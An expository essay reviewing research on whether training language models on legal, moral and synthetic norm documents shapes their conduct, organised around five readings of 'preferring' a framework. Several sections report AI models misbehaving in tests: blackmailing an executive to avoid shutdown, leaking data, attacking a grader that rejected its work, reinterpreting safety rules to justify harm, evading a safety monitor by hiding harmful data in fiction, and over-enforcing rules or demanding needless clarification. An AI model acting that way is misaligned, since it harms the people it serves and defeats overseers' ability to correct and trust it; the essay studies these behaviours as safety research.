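# Testing whether training on legal and moral texts makes a language model prefer legal and moral reasoning

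## The claim and the five things it could mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text. Some lawyers and AI researchers want part of that text to be a normative corpus, meaning a body of writing about what people or machines ought to do, such as statutes, court opinions, works of ethics, or a developer's written constitution for how its model should behave. A model trained on such a corpus will presumably know more law and moral philosophy. Proponents often hope it will also come to reason in legal or moral terms without being asked. That is hard to test, because a model that has only picked up the language of judges and philosophers writes much the same text as a model whose decisions depend on legal or moral reasons.

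Suppose a retailer has 4,000 electric heaters in a warehouse. Its operations manager gives a language model the sales figures, the storage costs and the log of customer returns, and asks for a plan to clear the stock before the quarter ends. Three entries in the log mention a melted casing, but the manager says nothing about safety, law or ethics. The model, which its developer had earlier trained on millions of pages of court opinions and moral philosophy, recommends holding the heaters back until an engineer has tested them. This recommendation doesn't show that the training made the model prefer legal and moral reasoning. The model might have given the same answer without that training, or it might have based the answer on the cost of refunds. Or the court opinions might have described so many companies held liable for faulty goods that a cautious memo was the most likely text to come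 next.

### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in text from a very large general collection. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) gives the example of "Once upon a", which a pretrained model will probably continue with "time". This stage produces a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, so when given the opening of a legal brief or a rant, it writes more of the same.

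Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or another model grade them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers may use either method to produce the familiar helpful assistant. Some add a stage between pretraining and assistant training, called midtraining, in which the model continues predicting text, but on documents selected for a purpose.

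Legal or moral texts can enter training at any of these points. A model trained on court opinions in pretraining or midtraining is rewarded for predicting what courts write, while a model trained on graded answers to dilemmas is rewarded for giving a certain kind of answer. Pretraining collections already contain a great deal of case law, legislation and legal commentary, so the realistic comparison is between models trained on more law and less, rather than between one that has learned law and one that has not.

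As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and they change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. If the melted casings affect the recommendation about the heaters, information about the casings must be in the activations and must affect what the model computes next.

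### Where the expectation comes from

The slogan for the legal version of the idea comes from Nay's (2023) article *Law Informs Code*, which began circulating in 2022. Nay starts from the problem that nobody can specify how good or bad every action would be in every situation. Training covers only a thin sample of situations, so a deployed system will often meet cases for which its designers gave it no adequate guidance. Legislators and parties to contracts face the same problem, and the law has long had ways around it. In a shorter forum post, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*, Nay (2022) gives the example of a rule against driving faster than 60 miles an hour, which produces the wrong result when a passenger will die without reaching a hospital in time. A legal standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, allows for the emergency, and centuries of court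 decisions show how to apply such standards to new facts.

Nay also treats public law as a knowledge base of "democratically endorsed values", each attached to an action in a particular situation. Surveys, paid labellers and developers' private convictions could supply values too, but none of them comes with an accepted procedure for settling disagreement, whereas a court can decide a legal dispute. Nay grants that law partly reflects who held political power at the time and is an imperfect summary of what citizens want. Nay proposes turning legal records into training data. For example, court opinions on investment advisers who breached their fiduciary duty (the obligation to put a client's interests before one's own) would be used to teach a model loyalty and care.

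All of this concerns what a model could learn about human aims and how people might state those aims more reliably. Nay explicitly sets aside law's usual role in deterring bad conduct and uses law as information. The argument does not depend on a model preferring legal reasons once it has learned them.

By 2026 the idea had grown into a research programme called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the programme and proposes using law as rules for AI systems to obey, as a source of interpretive methods for cases that instructions don't cover, and as a source of structures, such as the law of agency, for arranging who may do what on whose behalf. It presents legal compliance as a lower bound on safe and ethical behaviour, and lists extra legal text in pretraining as one of several possible interventions, alongside system prompts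 and output filters. It notes that most existing tests of legal reasoning measure ability, and calls for evaluations that cover a system's propensity to use accepted legal methods when it interprets its rules.

Kolt and colleagues come closest to describing an inner preference when they discuss systems that obey the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. One remedy they suggest is the "internal point of view", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a standard for their own conduct, rather than just wanting to avoid the penalty. They write that AI systems might "possibly" adopt it. This is a design goal, and they do not report that any training has achieved it.

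*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) is more ambitious about what models can learn from legal text. It argues that law, which most commentators treat as an umpire that calls fouls on badly behaved systems, could also be a coach whose solutions the systems imitate. Boeglin thinks law should be comparatively easy to learn because it offers both general principles and a huge supply of worked applications, and because lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics. As evidence of this agreement, Boeglin notes that federal appeal courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions that reach them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since appeal courts often defer to the court below and can affirm a ruling they would not have made.

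Boeglin defines a system as under control if it "internalizes human objectives and values as its own", or if its surroundings keep the risks of misalignment in check. The first condition is about conduct, though on its own the wording suggests an inner preference. Boeglin has already said that words such as "learning" and "understanding" imply no state of mind in the machine, and that what matters is whether it acts on human objectives and values.

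The "alignment by default" view leads to the same expectation without requiring a special corpus. On this view, ordinary pretraining text contains so many promises, excuses, accusations and justifications that a model cannot learn to predict the text without absorbing their structure. *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that pretraining leaves a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help relates to harm, and that fine-tuning selects from this prior rather than building values from nothing. The expected result is a partly aligned model that also has human vices.

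The essayist cites a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their fine-tuned versions predicted human choices in strategic games. The base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly ten to one in games with repeated rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, while the fine-tuned models predicted better in single-round games. This is decent evidence that pretraining captures how people behave, but much weaker evidence about how a model is itself disposed to behave, because a model can predict retaliation well without being inclined to retaliate.

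The essay names two findings that would count against its view: base models whose resemblance to human behaviour did not vary with the framing of the prompt, and a system trained without human-made material that fine-tuning could align just as easily. Both are weak tests, because a model that could only imitate moral talk would probably pass them. The essayist partly concedes this with the example of an actor who plays saints and villains equally well but is not a saint as a result. The essayist replies that such a model has still internalised the structure that makes later training work. That may well be right, but the later training would still have to supply the disposition itself.

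### Understanding and caring

Readers on online forums objected almost at once that Nay's proposal addressed the wrong problem. They argued that a highly capable system will understand the law and what people want anyway, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Fraudsters often understand trust very well, and the person best placed to find a loophole in a tax statute is someone who knows it thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues see the same danger in systems that score well on tests of legal compliance while exploiting loopholes, although they add that lawyers do something similar for clients every day.

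In *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*, Nay wrote that law turns human values into legible directives. One reader replied that a directive is legible only relative to an interpreter, and that law has so far had human interpreters. A system that did not try to follow the spirit of the law as people recognise it would not find in the statutes what Nay finds there. Another reader doubted that there is a single body of law to learn from. A system aligned with Sharia might suit secular Western countries badly, and Americans and Chinese people might each dislike the other's law. Contract and commercial law may have a common core across cultures, but family law and the regulation of sexual conduct probably have less in common.

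Some laws are also wicked. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they admit that a system free to choose which laws to follow would itself threaten the rule of law. The phrase "legal and moral reasoning" hides this conflict. Court opinions and works of ethics can support opposite actions, so a preference for one kind of reason may be a preference against the other. The heater case cannot show which kind a model has absorbed, because product liability law and common decency both favour testing the heaters.

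Nay can fairly reply that an agent that cared about its client but could not work out what loyalty required in an unfamiliar deal would still do damage, so specifying the target is part of the problem, though not all of it. In addition to legal texts, Nay's plan included feedback from practising attorneys, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million, with the stated aim of teaching systems to follow the spirit of the law in a way humans can recognise. To the objection that some laws are bad, Nay can answer that every other source of values is also contestable, and that law at least has a public procedure for correcting itself. Boeglin adds that the remedy for an unjust law is to reform it for everybody.

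I would not want more from the reply than it can give, and neither should a tester.

The reply succeeds because it limits the proposal to understanding, plus whatever the attorneys' feedback adds. A reader in the same forum thread suggested holding back part of the legal record, such as every decision on one topic or after a certain date, and checking whether the model can predict it. That is a sound test of whether legal understanding extends to new material, but a model that predicted every held-back decision might still give those decisions no weight in its own choices.

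In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes this gap by dividing normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, into two parts. Analytical competence is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical or behavioural competence is being disposed to take those actions. Some people know the right thing but are disinclined to do it, while others reason badly about ethics but behave well by instinct. Lazar thinks today's models probably reason about moral questions better than the median human. But he says that the lab's work so far has mostly concerned analytical competence, and that the bet that this will lead to practical competence could turn out wrong, since people who want to become better don't usually start with advanced study of moral philosophy.

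### Five readings

Lazar's division is the right place to start, but a test needs finer distinctions. A model's disposition to act well might appear only when the prompt hints at ethics. It might also produce the right action for reasons unrelated to ethics, or disappear as soon as the model faces a deadline. The table separates five claims about a trained model. A framework, as the table uses the term, is a systematic way of deciding what is right or lawful, such as utilitarianism (choose whatever produces the most well-being), deontology (respect duties and rights even when the consequences are worse) or adherence to precedent.

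| Reading | What it claims about the model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The model can produce and recognise the vocabulary and style of the framework, whether or not the framework's reasons drive its decisions. | Even when a prompt requests the framework's language, experts find the terms missing or misused, and the model cannot pick out text written in that style. |
| Competence | The model applies the framework correctly when asked to. | On new cases, its verdict stays the same when the decisive fact changes, or flips when an irrelevant fact does. |
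| Default use | The model applies the framework without a request or a cue. | The framework's considerations enter its answers only after a cue, such as the word "legal" or the format of an ethics exam. |
| Causal use | The framework's considerations, as represented inside the model, change its decision. | Researchers find those representations in the activations and remove or reverse them, and the decision stays the same. |
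| Priority under conflict | The model follows the framework when another goal, instruction or incentive points the other way. | Its choices go over to the rival side once a rival appears, although the facts that matter to the framework have not changed. |

Each row describes a property of a model. The original expectation also claims that the normative corpus produced the property, which could be false even if the model has it. If an otherwise identical model trained without the extra legal and moral text behaves the same way, the corpus did not produce the property.

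In the heater example, fluency is the easiest thing to find, since the memo mentions a duty to warn and a foreseeable risk of harm. One test is to delete the three melted casings from the log and run the request again. If the memo still includes those phrases, they didn't depend on the evidence of danger. A fluent model could also recommend selling all the heaters by Friday and claim that the company has exercised reasonable care.

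Competence is the ability to reason well about a legal question once someone asks it. If the manager asks whether the company would be negligent if it sold the heaters now, a competent model's answer uses the returns log as evidence of what the company knew before the sale. If the reports had arrived only after the last heater left the warehouse, the question would have been about warnings and recalls, and the answer should change accordingly. Nay's argument requires only this competence from a model, and it can be sound even if the model never considers negligence until someone brings it up.

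The manager's original request tests default use because it doesn't ask about negligence. The model passes if it picks out the melted casings and treats the danger to customers as a reason to wait. Passing one such case is consistent with default use but doesn't establish it. A melted casing is an alarming detail that may act as a cue by itself. A prudent accountant with no interest in ethics would also want the heaters tested, because fires lead to refunds and lawsuits.

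Causal use concerns which considerations affect the computation between the prompt and the answer. The model may decide to hold the stock because of the refund costs, then add a paragraph on customer safety because memos of this sort usually contain one. A reader could not tell from the memo whether this had happened. A researcher with access to the activations could try to suppress the model's representation of the danger to customers, leave the refund costs alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the researcher would need to check the result, because the model may also represent the danger in places the intervention missed. This test doesn't require a view on machine consciousness, so Boeglin can set states of mind aside and still ask which considerations the computation depends on.

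In the fifth test, for priority under conflict, the manager adds that head office will close the site unless the heaters are gone by Friday. The danger to customers is unchanged, but the model must now weigh it against the threat of closure. The Cosmos Institute essayist describes how this can go wrong in Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. During a coding task, another model graded Mythos's work and rejected it, and Mythos tried to attack the grader. The essayist reads this as the kind of corner-cutting humans do under pressure, and so as compatible with a normative prior learned from human text. That may be right, but a prior that gives way under pressure fails this test, however often it shapes behaviour when there is no such pressure.

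Firmness can also mislead. Lazar reports that training models to abide by their own rules has the unwelcome side effect of making them press users to comply with other rules, including absurd, unjust and illegitimate ones. Such a model would score well on priority under conflict whenever the framework happened to agree with a posted rule, even though the framework's reasons might have played no part.

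The five readings grow more demanding from top to bottom, but a model that satisfies one doesn't necessarily satisfy those above it. A model could resist every incentive out of a trained habit of refusal and still fail on causal use. Another could behave like Lazar's instinctively decent person but have little competence in any theory. To show that training on law and ethics gives a model an inclination of its own, we would need to find default use, causal use and priority under conflict together, plus evidence that the corpus produced them. In the retailer example, the model would have to raise the danger to customers unprompted, hold the heaters back because of that danger, and keep holding them back after the message from head office. The same model trained without the corpus would have to release them.

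## What training on documents about norms has changed

In 2026 several research groups trained one copy of a model on documents about norms and compared its behavior with that of a copy trained without them. Very little of the text was law or moral philosophy. Language models wrote most of it for this training, as blog posts, memos, research papers and short stories about how an AI system behaves or ought to behave. Training on these documents has changed what models choose, sometimes by a lot. It has also produced some models that endorse a set of rules in conversation but break them when carrying out tasks.

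### How researchers write the documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a short text, called the universe context, that describes a world where the lesson is already true. It might say that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a constitution for its models and that Claude acts on it. A language model splits this text into separate facts, lists kinds of document in which each fact could come up, sketches ideas for each kind, and then writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a run with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type, and one to ten documents per idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and probably around 180,000 documents. The model being trained learns to predict the next token in these documents, as it did in pretraining. Unlike assistant training data, the documents are not formatted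 as conversations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to produce varied training documents. Claude lists about a hundred document types and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Anthropic instructs it to include some documents that criticise the constitution or take no side, and not to invent experts or use overused surnames. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites the drafts.

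Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with chats as a training format. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content, and trained separate models on the chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it. The researchers suspect this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, while chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

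Developers rarely train a model on the documents alone. General chat training usually follows, and most of these studies add demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant does what the norms require. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adds a third stage, in which a judge model rewards answers that comply with a constitution. A change in the final model may come from the documents, the later stages, or the combination, so the most informative experiments vary only the documents.

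### One set of examples, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on documents could determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Their examples were chats in which the assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like cheap, accessible things, because they like American things, or just because they like cream cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America, and generated a corpus from each. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model, on each corpus and then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

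The first model then preferred the cheaper option in art, transport and fashion, which the chats had never covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and general chats, but not the cheese chats, showed the same leanings more weakly. This is a modest case of default use, since each model applied a value to subjects where no demonstration had.

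Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They separated two ways in which it could have worked. The documents might change what a model learns from the cheese chats, or they might simply push it towards the value by themselves. If T measures how strongly a model shows the value, the first explanation predicts that

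T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

The expression is the effect of the documents on models that also had the chats minus their effect on models that didn't, so it is zero if the documents add the same amount either way. Of the twelve results, one for each of six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. Three of the six models were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each condition only once, so a single figure doesn't mean much, but overall the effect looks small and appears in only some cases.

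The evidence for the second explanation was stronger. Training on text that praised American things made models more pro-American. This may be the more relevant finding for training on court opinions, because they don't come with matching demonstrations.

### Blackmail and leaked data

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, their field's term for harmful acts by which an AI agent protects itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles email for a fictional company, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and comes across a way to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The specification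 had the same subject as the test, but the demonstrations were short conversations without any email or tools, so their format was very different from the test's.

After training on both documents and demonstrations, harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models. Demonstrations alone, with written reasoning about the specification included in the answers, brought the rates down to 48% and 14%, so adding the documents lowered them by a further 43 and 7 percentage points. When Baines and colleagues measured the released models again, they got 48% without the documents and 3% with them for Qwen2.5, but 14% and 11% for Qwen3. With enough demonstrations, Qwen3 came close to zero whether or not it had trained on the documents. But models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given level.

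Kutasov and colleagues got a large effect from documents without such demonstrations. In their test, the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The comparison model had the same generic chat training, which was not designed to teach any particular conduct, so the documents and stories must account for the fall. Many of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and described ordinary difficult conversations. The rate was still falling when the corpus reached 350 million tokens.

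Kutasov and colleagues give an explanation close to the "normative prior" of the Cosmos Institute essay. They think that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by predicting, from pretraining text, what an AI would do. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this account, constitutional documents and stories work by changing what the model predicts an AI will do.

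A low blackmail rate is evidence about only one kind of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four others in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Reasons, rules and good behaviour without either

One of the blackmailing models described by Kutasov and colleagues wrote that its plan was "an ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail, but went ahead because the stakes were high. Its moral vocabulary did not change what it did, which raises the question of whether training on better reasons would help more than training on better actions.

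The researchers generated scenarios much like the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do anything wrong. Training on these reduced misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, only from 22% to 15%. For a second set, they gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again declined every time, but it discussed its ethics and values more often. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The result was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

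The most effective dataset was the one least like the test. It contained 3 million tokens of "difficult advice", in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Although the dilemmas were the user's, this training improved the model's conduct in its own dilemmas as much as a far larger set of test-like scenarios did. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The misconduct rate was about 1% with this step, compared with 19% without it, which was not far below the starting rate.

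The assistant declines in both sets of test-like transcripts, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of what it writes. This is good evidence that training on reasons changes conduct more than training on good behaviour alone, but it doesn't show which part of the reasoning causes the change. The fuller answers also discuss the temptation at greater length, and a model might learn from them to notice when it is facing one, whatever values it then applies. "Reasoning" here means the explanation that the assistant gives openly, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking stage.

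Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying the documents. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the second's length. Models trained on either longer version behaved better than models trained on the rules alone. The difference was clearest for what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5 this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

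Policy misuse is the loophole problem from the debate about Nay's proposal. If the result carried over to law, it would be a reason to train on court opinions rather than statutes, because judges normally have to explain why a rule applies and legislatures often don't. None of these studies tested this.

### Stories about good and bad machines

The documents so far all recommended good conduct. A model might have improved because of what they recommended, or just because they discussed the subject at length. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a second corpus on the same subject with the opposite message.

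In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 4,174 questions. Each question offered an AI a choice between an action its developers would want and one that would help it gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AIs choose well in one version of the corpus and badly in the other. They wrote no documents for the remaining questions, which came from textbook chapters. The table gives the share of bad choices before any assistant training.

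| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus accounts of AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus accounts of AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Accounts of good choices had a large effect, even on questions the documents had not covered, while accounts of bad choices had a small effect, and only on questions the documents had covered. All the models then received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on accounts of good choices chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on accounts of bad choices now also did better than the one trained on ordinary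 text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily once a model has learned plenty about it.

A model that has only learned to predict can easily do well on this test. Tice and colleagues say it measures how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" character will behave, and a model trained on several million documents about upright AI characters should predict upright behaviour. They also note that their models are small and that they could not afford to repeat the training runs.

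In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

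On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. That order did not hold in more realistic chats, which tested compliance with OpenAI's published rules, deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, among other things. The models trained on good and bad accounts scored about the same on all but two of these tests. The model trained on good accounts did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad accounts did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing in hard trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents on every chat test, and substantially better on those two. When the models worked as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

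If accounts of bad behaviour and accounts of good behaviour both improve a model's conduct, the moral direction of the text is probably not the cause. OpenAI's researchers tentatively suggest that both kinds of document make AI misconduct a prominent topic. The model may then recognise opportunities for misconduct more readily, or reinforcement learning may need fewer examples to teach good conduct. The researchers say they have no good explanation for the cases where accounts of bad behaviour worked better. They also raise the less welcome possibility that documents about AI safety teach a model to recognise safety tests.

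When training on a legal corpus appears to make a model prefer legal reasoning, salience is a serious alternative explanation. Court opinions would make liability a prominent topic whichever side won. A model trained on them might mention the melted heater casings because liability had become familiar, without giving legal reasons any weight in its decision. A study would need to control for this, most obviously with a corpus that carries the opposite message.

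### Reciting the rules

Kutasov and colleagues say the main risk of their method is that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Across many experimental models, however, better recall of the constitution correlated with answers to open-ended questions that followed it more closely, and models that did better on those questions blackmailed less. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

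The correlation between better recall and less blackmail is limited evidence that models use the constitution to make decisions. The models were trained on different amounts of constitutional text, and the researchers report that larger corpora gave lower blackmail rates. More text could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately, for example by supplying both facts about the constitution and more examples of well-behaved AI characters. Recall and blackmail rates would then be correlated even if no model used the constitution to make decisions. Ruling this out would require comparing models trained on the same amount of text but with different recall, or changing what a single model can recall and testing whether its behavior changes.

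But the same researchers also found that, after the training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when the researchers added high-quality demonstrations of constitutional answers, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. The models had evidently learned some of the material as information about a character called Claude, which they did not fully apply when asked about themselves.

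Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's production models, to show a list of positive traits. One set of training data described Gemini as having the traits, in forum threads, emails and research papers. Another consisted of chats in which the assistant displayed them. The team tested the model's knowledge of the traits by asking questions like "What are three important values?" and counting how often the answers matched the list. They tested its conduct in unfamiliar situations, such as a long conversation with a client whose delusions grow worse. Documents taught the list much better than chats did, but the early document-trained models could state the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The chats improved results on all four tests of conduct. After weeks of failed attempts, the documents improved results on most of those tests too,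 often adding to the benefit of the chats.

The team also found a problem that would probably arise with a legal corpus. They had tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible on its own, but almost all of them called for clarification, and the model began to ask for it even when given "What is 1+1?" A model trained on thousands of disputes might likewise find a legal issue in an order for paper clips. This failure to tell when a framework applies would look like default use of the framework.

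Baines and colleagues separated talk from conduct most completely. They invented a shipping world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews under a seven-clause charter that resembles a short statute. For instance, a crew must have enough skill for the run, and among qualified crews the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then showed it 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price always picked the same crew. In test cases where the two diverged, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, even though the crew the charter required cost about 50% more on average.

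Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model trained on this mixture followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it was hardly distinguishable from the first model. It knew the clauses about as well and was about as likely to say that it preferred following rules to making a profit.

Charter training was also only partly effective for rules that were not demonstrated. When the demonstrations covered five of the seven clauses, training on documents about all seven raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. A smaller model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described these two clauses in general terms without working through cases. Statutes are written largely in general terms, so this result also slightly favours case law. In a companion experiment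 with an invented programming language, practice on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the rest. In the largest model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from about 75% to 50%.

These results come from artificial worlds, mostly with one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also say that developers probably have better methods than the public ones the study copied. Their repeat of the email-agent experiment from Li and colleagues gave a less stark result. With 2% of the demonstrations reversed, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% in models that had trained on the documents, against 65% in models that had not. The documents gave real protection at that level, but with 20% of the demonstrations reversed, the rate was back to that of the original model.

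Fluency can survive a change in conduct, and it can also inflate test scores. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on a few thousand documents that linked helpful, honest AI to compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But the first model was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents, which deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings", and graded the test, so it may have given higher scores to its own phrasing. The first model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated chat training.

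### Why the results disagree

Anthropic found that the benefits of constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that the effects of stories mostly vanished. Both findings can be right because the experiments differed in at least three ways.

The most obvious explanation for the different results is the content of the documents. Anthropic's documents discuss principles, explain them and narrate the thoughts of characters who apply them. The documents OpenAI borrowed from Tice and colleagues present scenarios, each with a choice and some account of why the AI avoided the alternative. OpenAI itself suggests that material conveying knowledge of a specification, or reasoning about how to comply with it, might work better. Comparisons of bare rules with explained ones support this view, though none compared explained principles with scenarios while keeping everything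 else equal.

Later training probably matters at least as much. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's persistence experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, which did nothing to reinforce what the documents had taught. Baines and colleagues varied this stage and kept the documents the same. Documents about the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points over a control when the model learned the shipping task by imitating decisions, but by 8 when it learned the task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted charter phrases word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

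The third difference is how closely the test resembles the documents. In OpenAI's experiment, the gap between good and bad accounts closed as the tests moved from matching questions to chats and then to agents, while the model and the documents stayed the same. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's blackmail test was very different from essays about a constitution, and the documents still helped.

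### From an AI's constitution to a statute book

To act on a constitution that describes Claude, a model has to learn what the document requires and treat itself as Claude. A products liability opinion describes a manufacturer that sold a dangerous heater and holds that the manufacturer owes money. For the opinion to affect the model's advice, the model would have to extract a standard of care from it, apply that standard to a different company, and treat the standard as a reason for its own recommendation. The constitutional experiments don't test those steps, and the models in them only partly made even the easier identification between "Claude" and "you".

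The other corpora are also about AIs. The stories are about AIs, the charter binds AI clerks, the Gemini documents are about Gemini, and the animal documents present compassion as part of an AI assistant's identity. None of these experiments used statutes, court judgments or moral philosophy, so they are indirect evidence about what such texts would do. Ordinary legal text could well have a weaker effect.

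The difficult-advice dataset is the best reason to expect some transfer. Its norms governed what a user should do, but training on them changed the model's own behavior. Still, the text was in the assistant's own voice and Claude had rewritten it to fit a constitution for AI, so it is something between a constitution and a casebook. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. This gives some reason to hope that legal commentary, which is plentiful, would also be effective.

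Screening a legal corpus for harmful passages would not show what a model will learn from it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude, on their instructions, had written training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. Claude did this mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. It took many deliberate attempts, but data that nobody designed to cause misconduct can also cause it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that after a model was fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers to open questions (5.88%) were misaligned. Law reports are full of detailed accounts of fraud, negligence and breach of trust, nearly all presented with disapproval. Only tests of a model's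 behaviour can show whether it picks up the disapproval or the conduct when trained on them.

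## Training on answers from an ethical theory or from legal practice

The documents in those experiments mostly described how an AI behaves or ought to behave. Developers can also train a model on examples in which someone has already applied a norm to a case, such as dilemmas with the answer a utilitarian would give, everyday situations with a verdict, or clients' questions with a lawyer's reply.

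### Rewarding a model for deciding like a utilitarian

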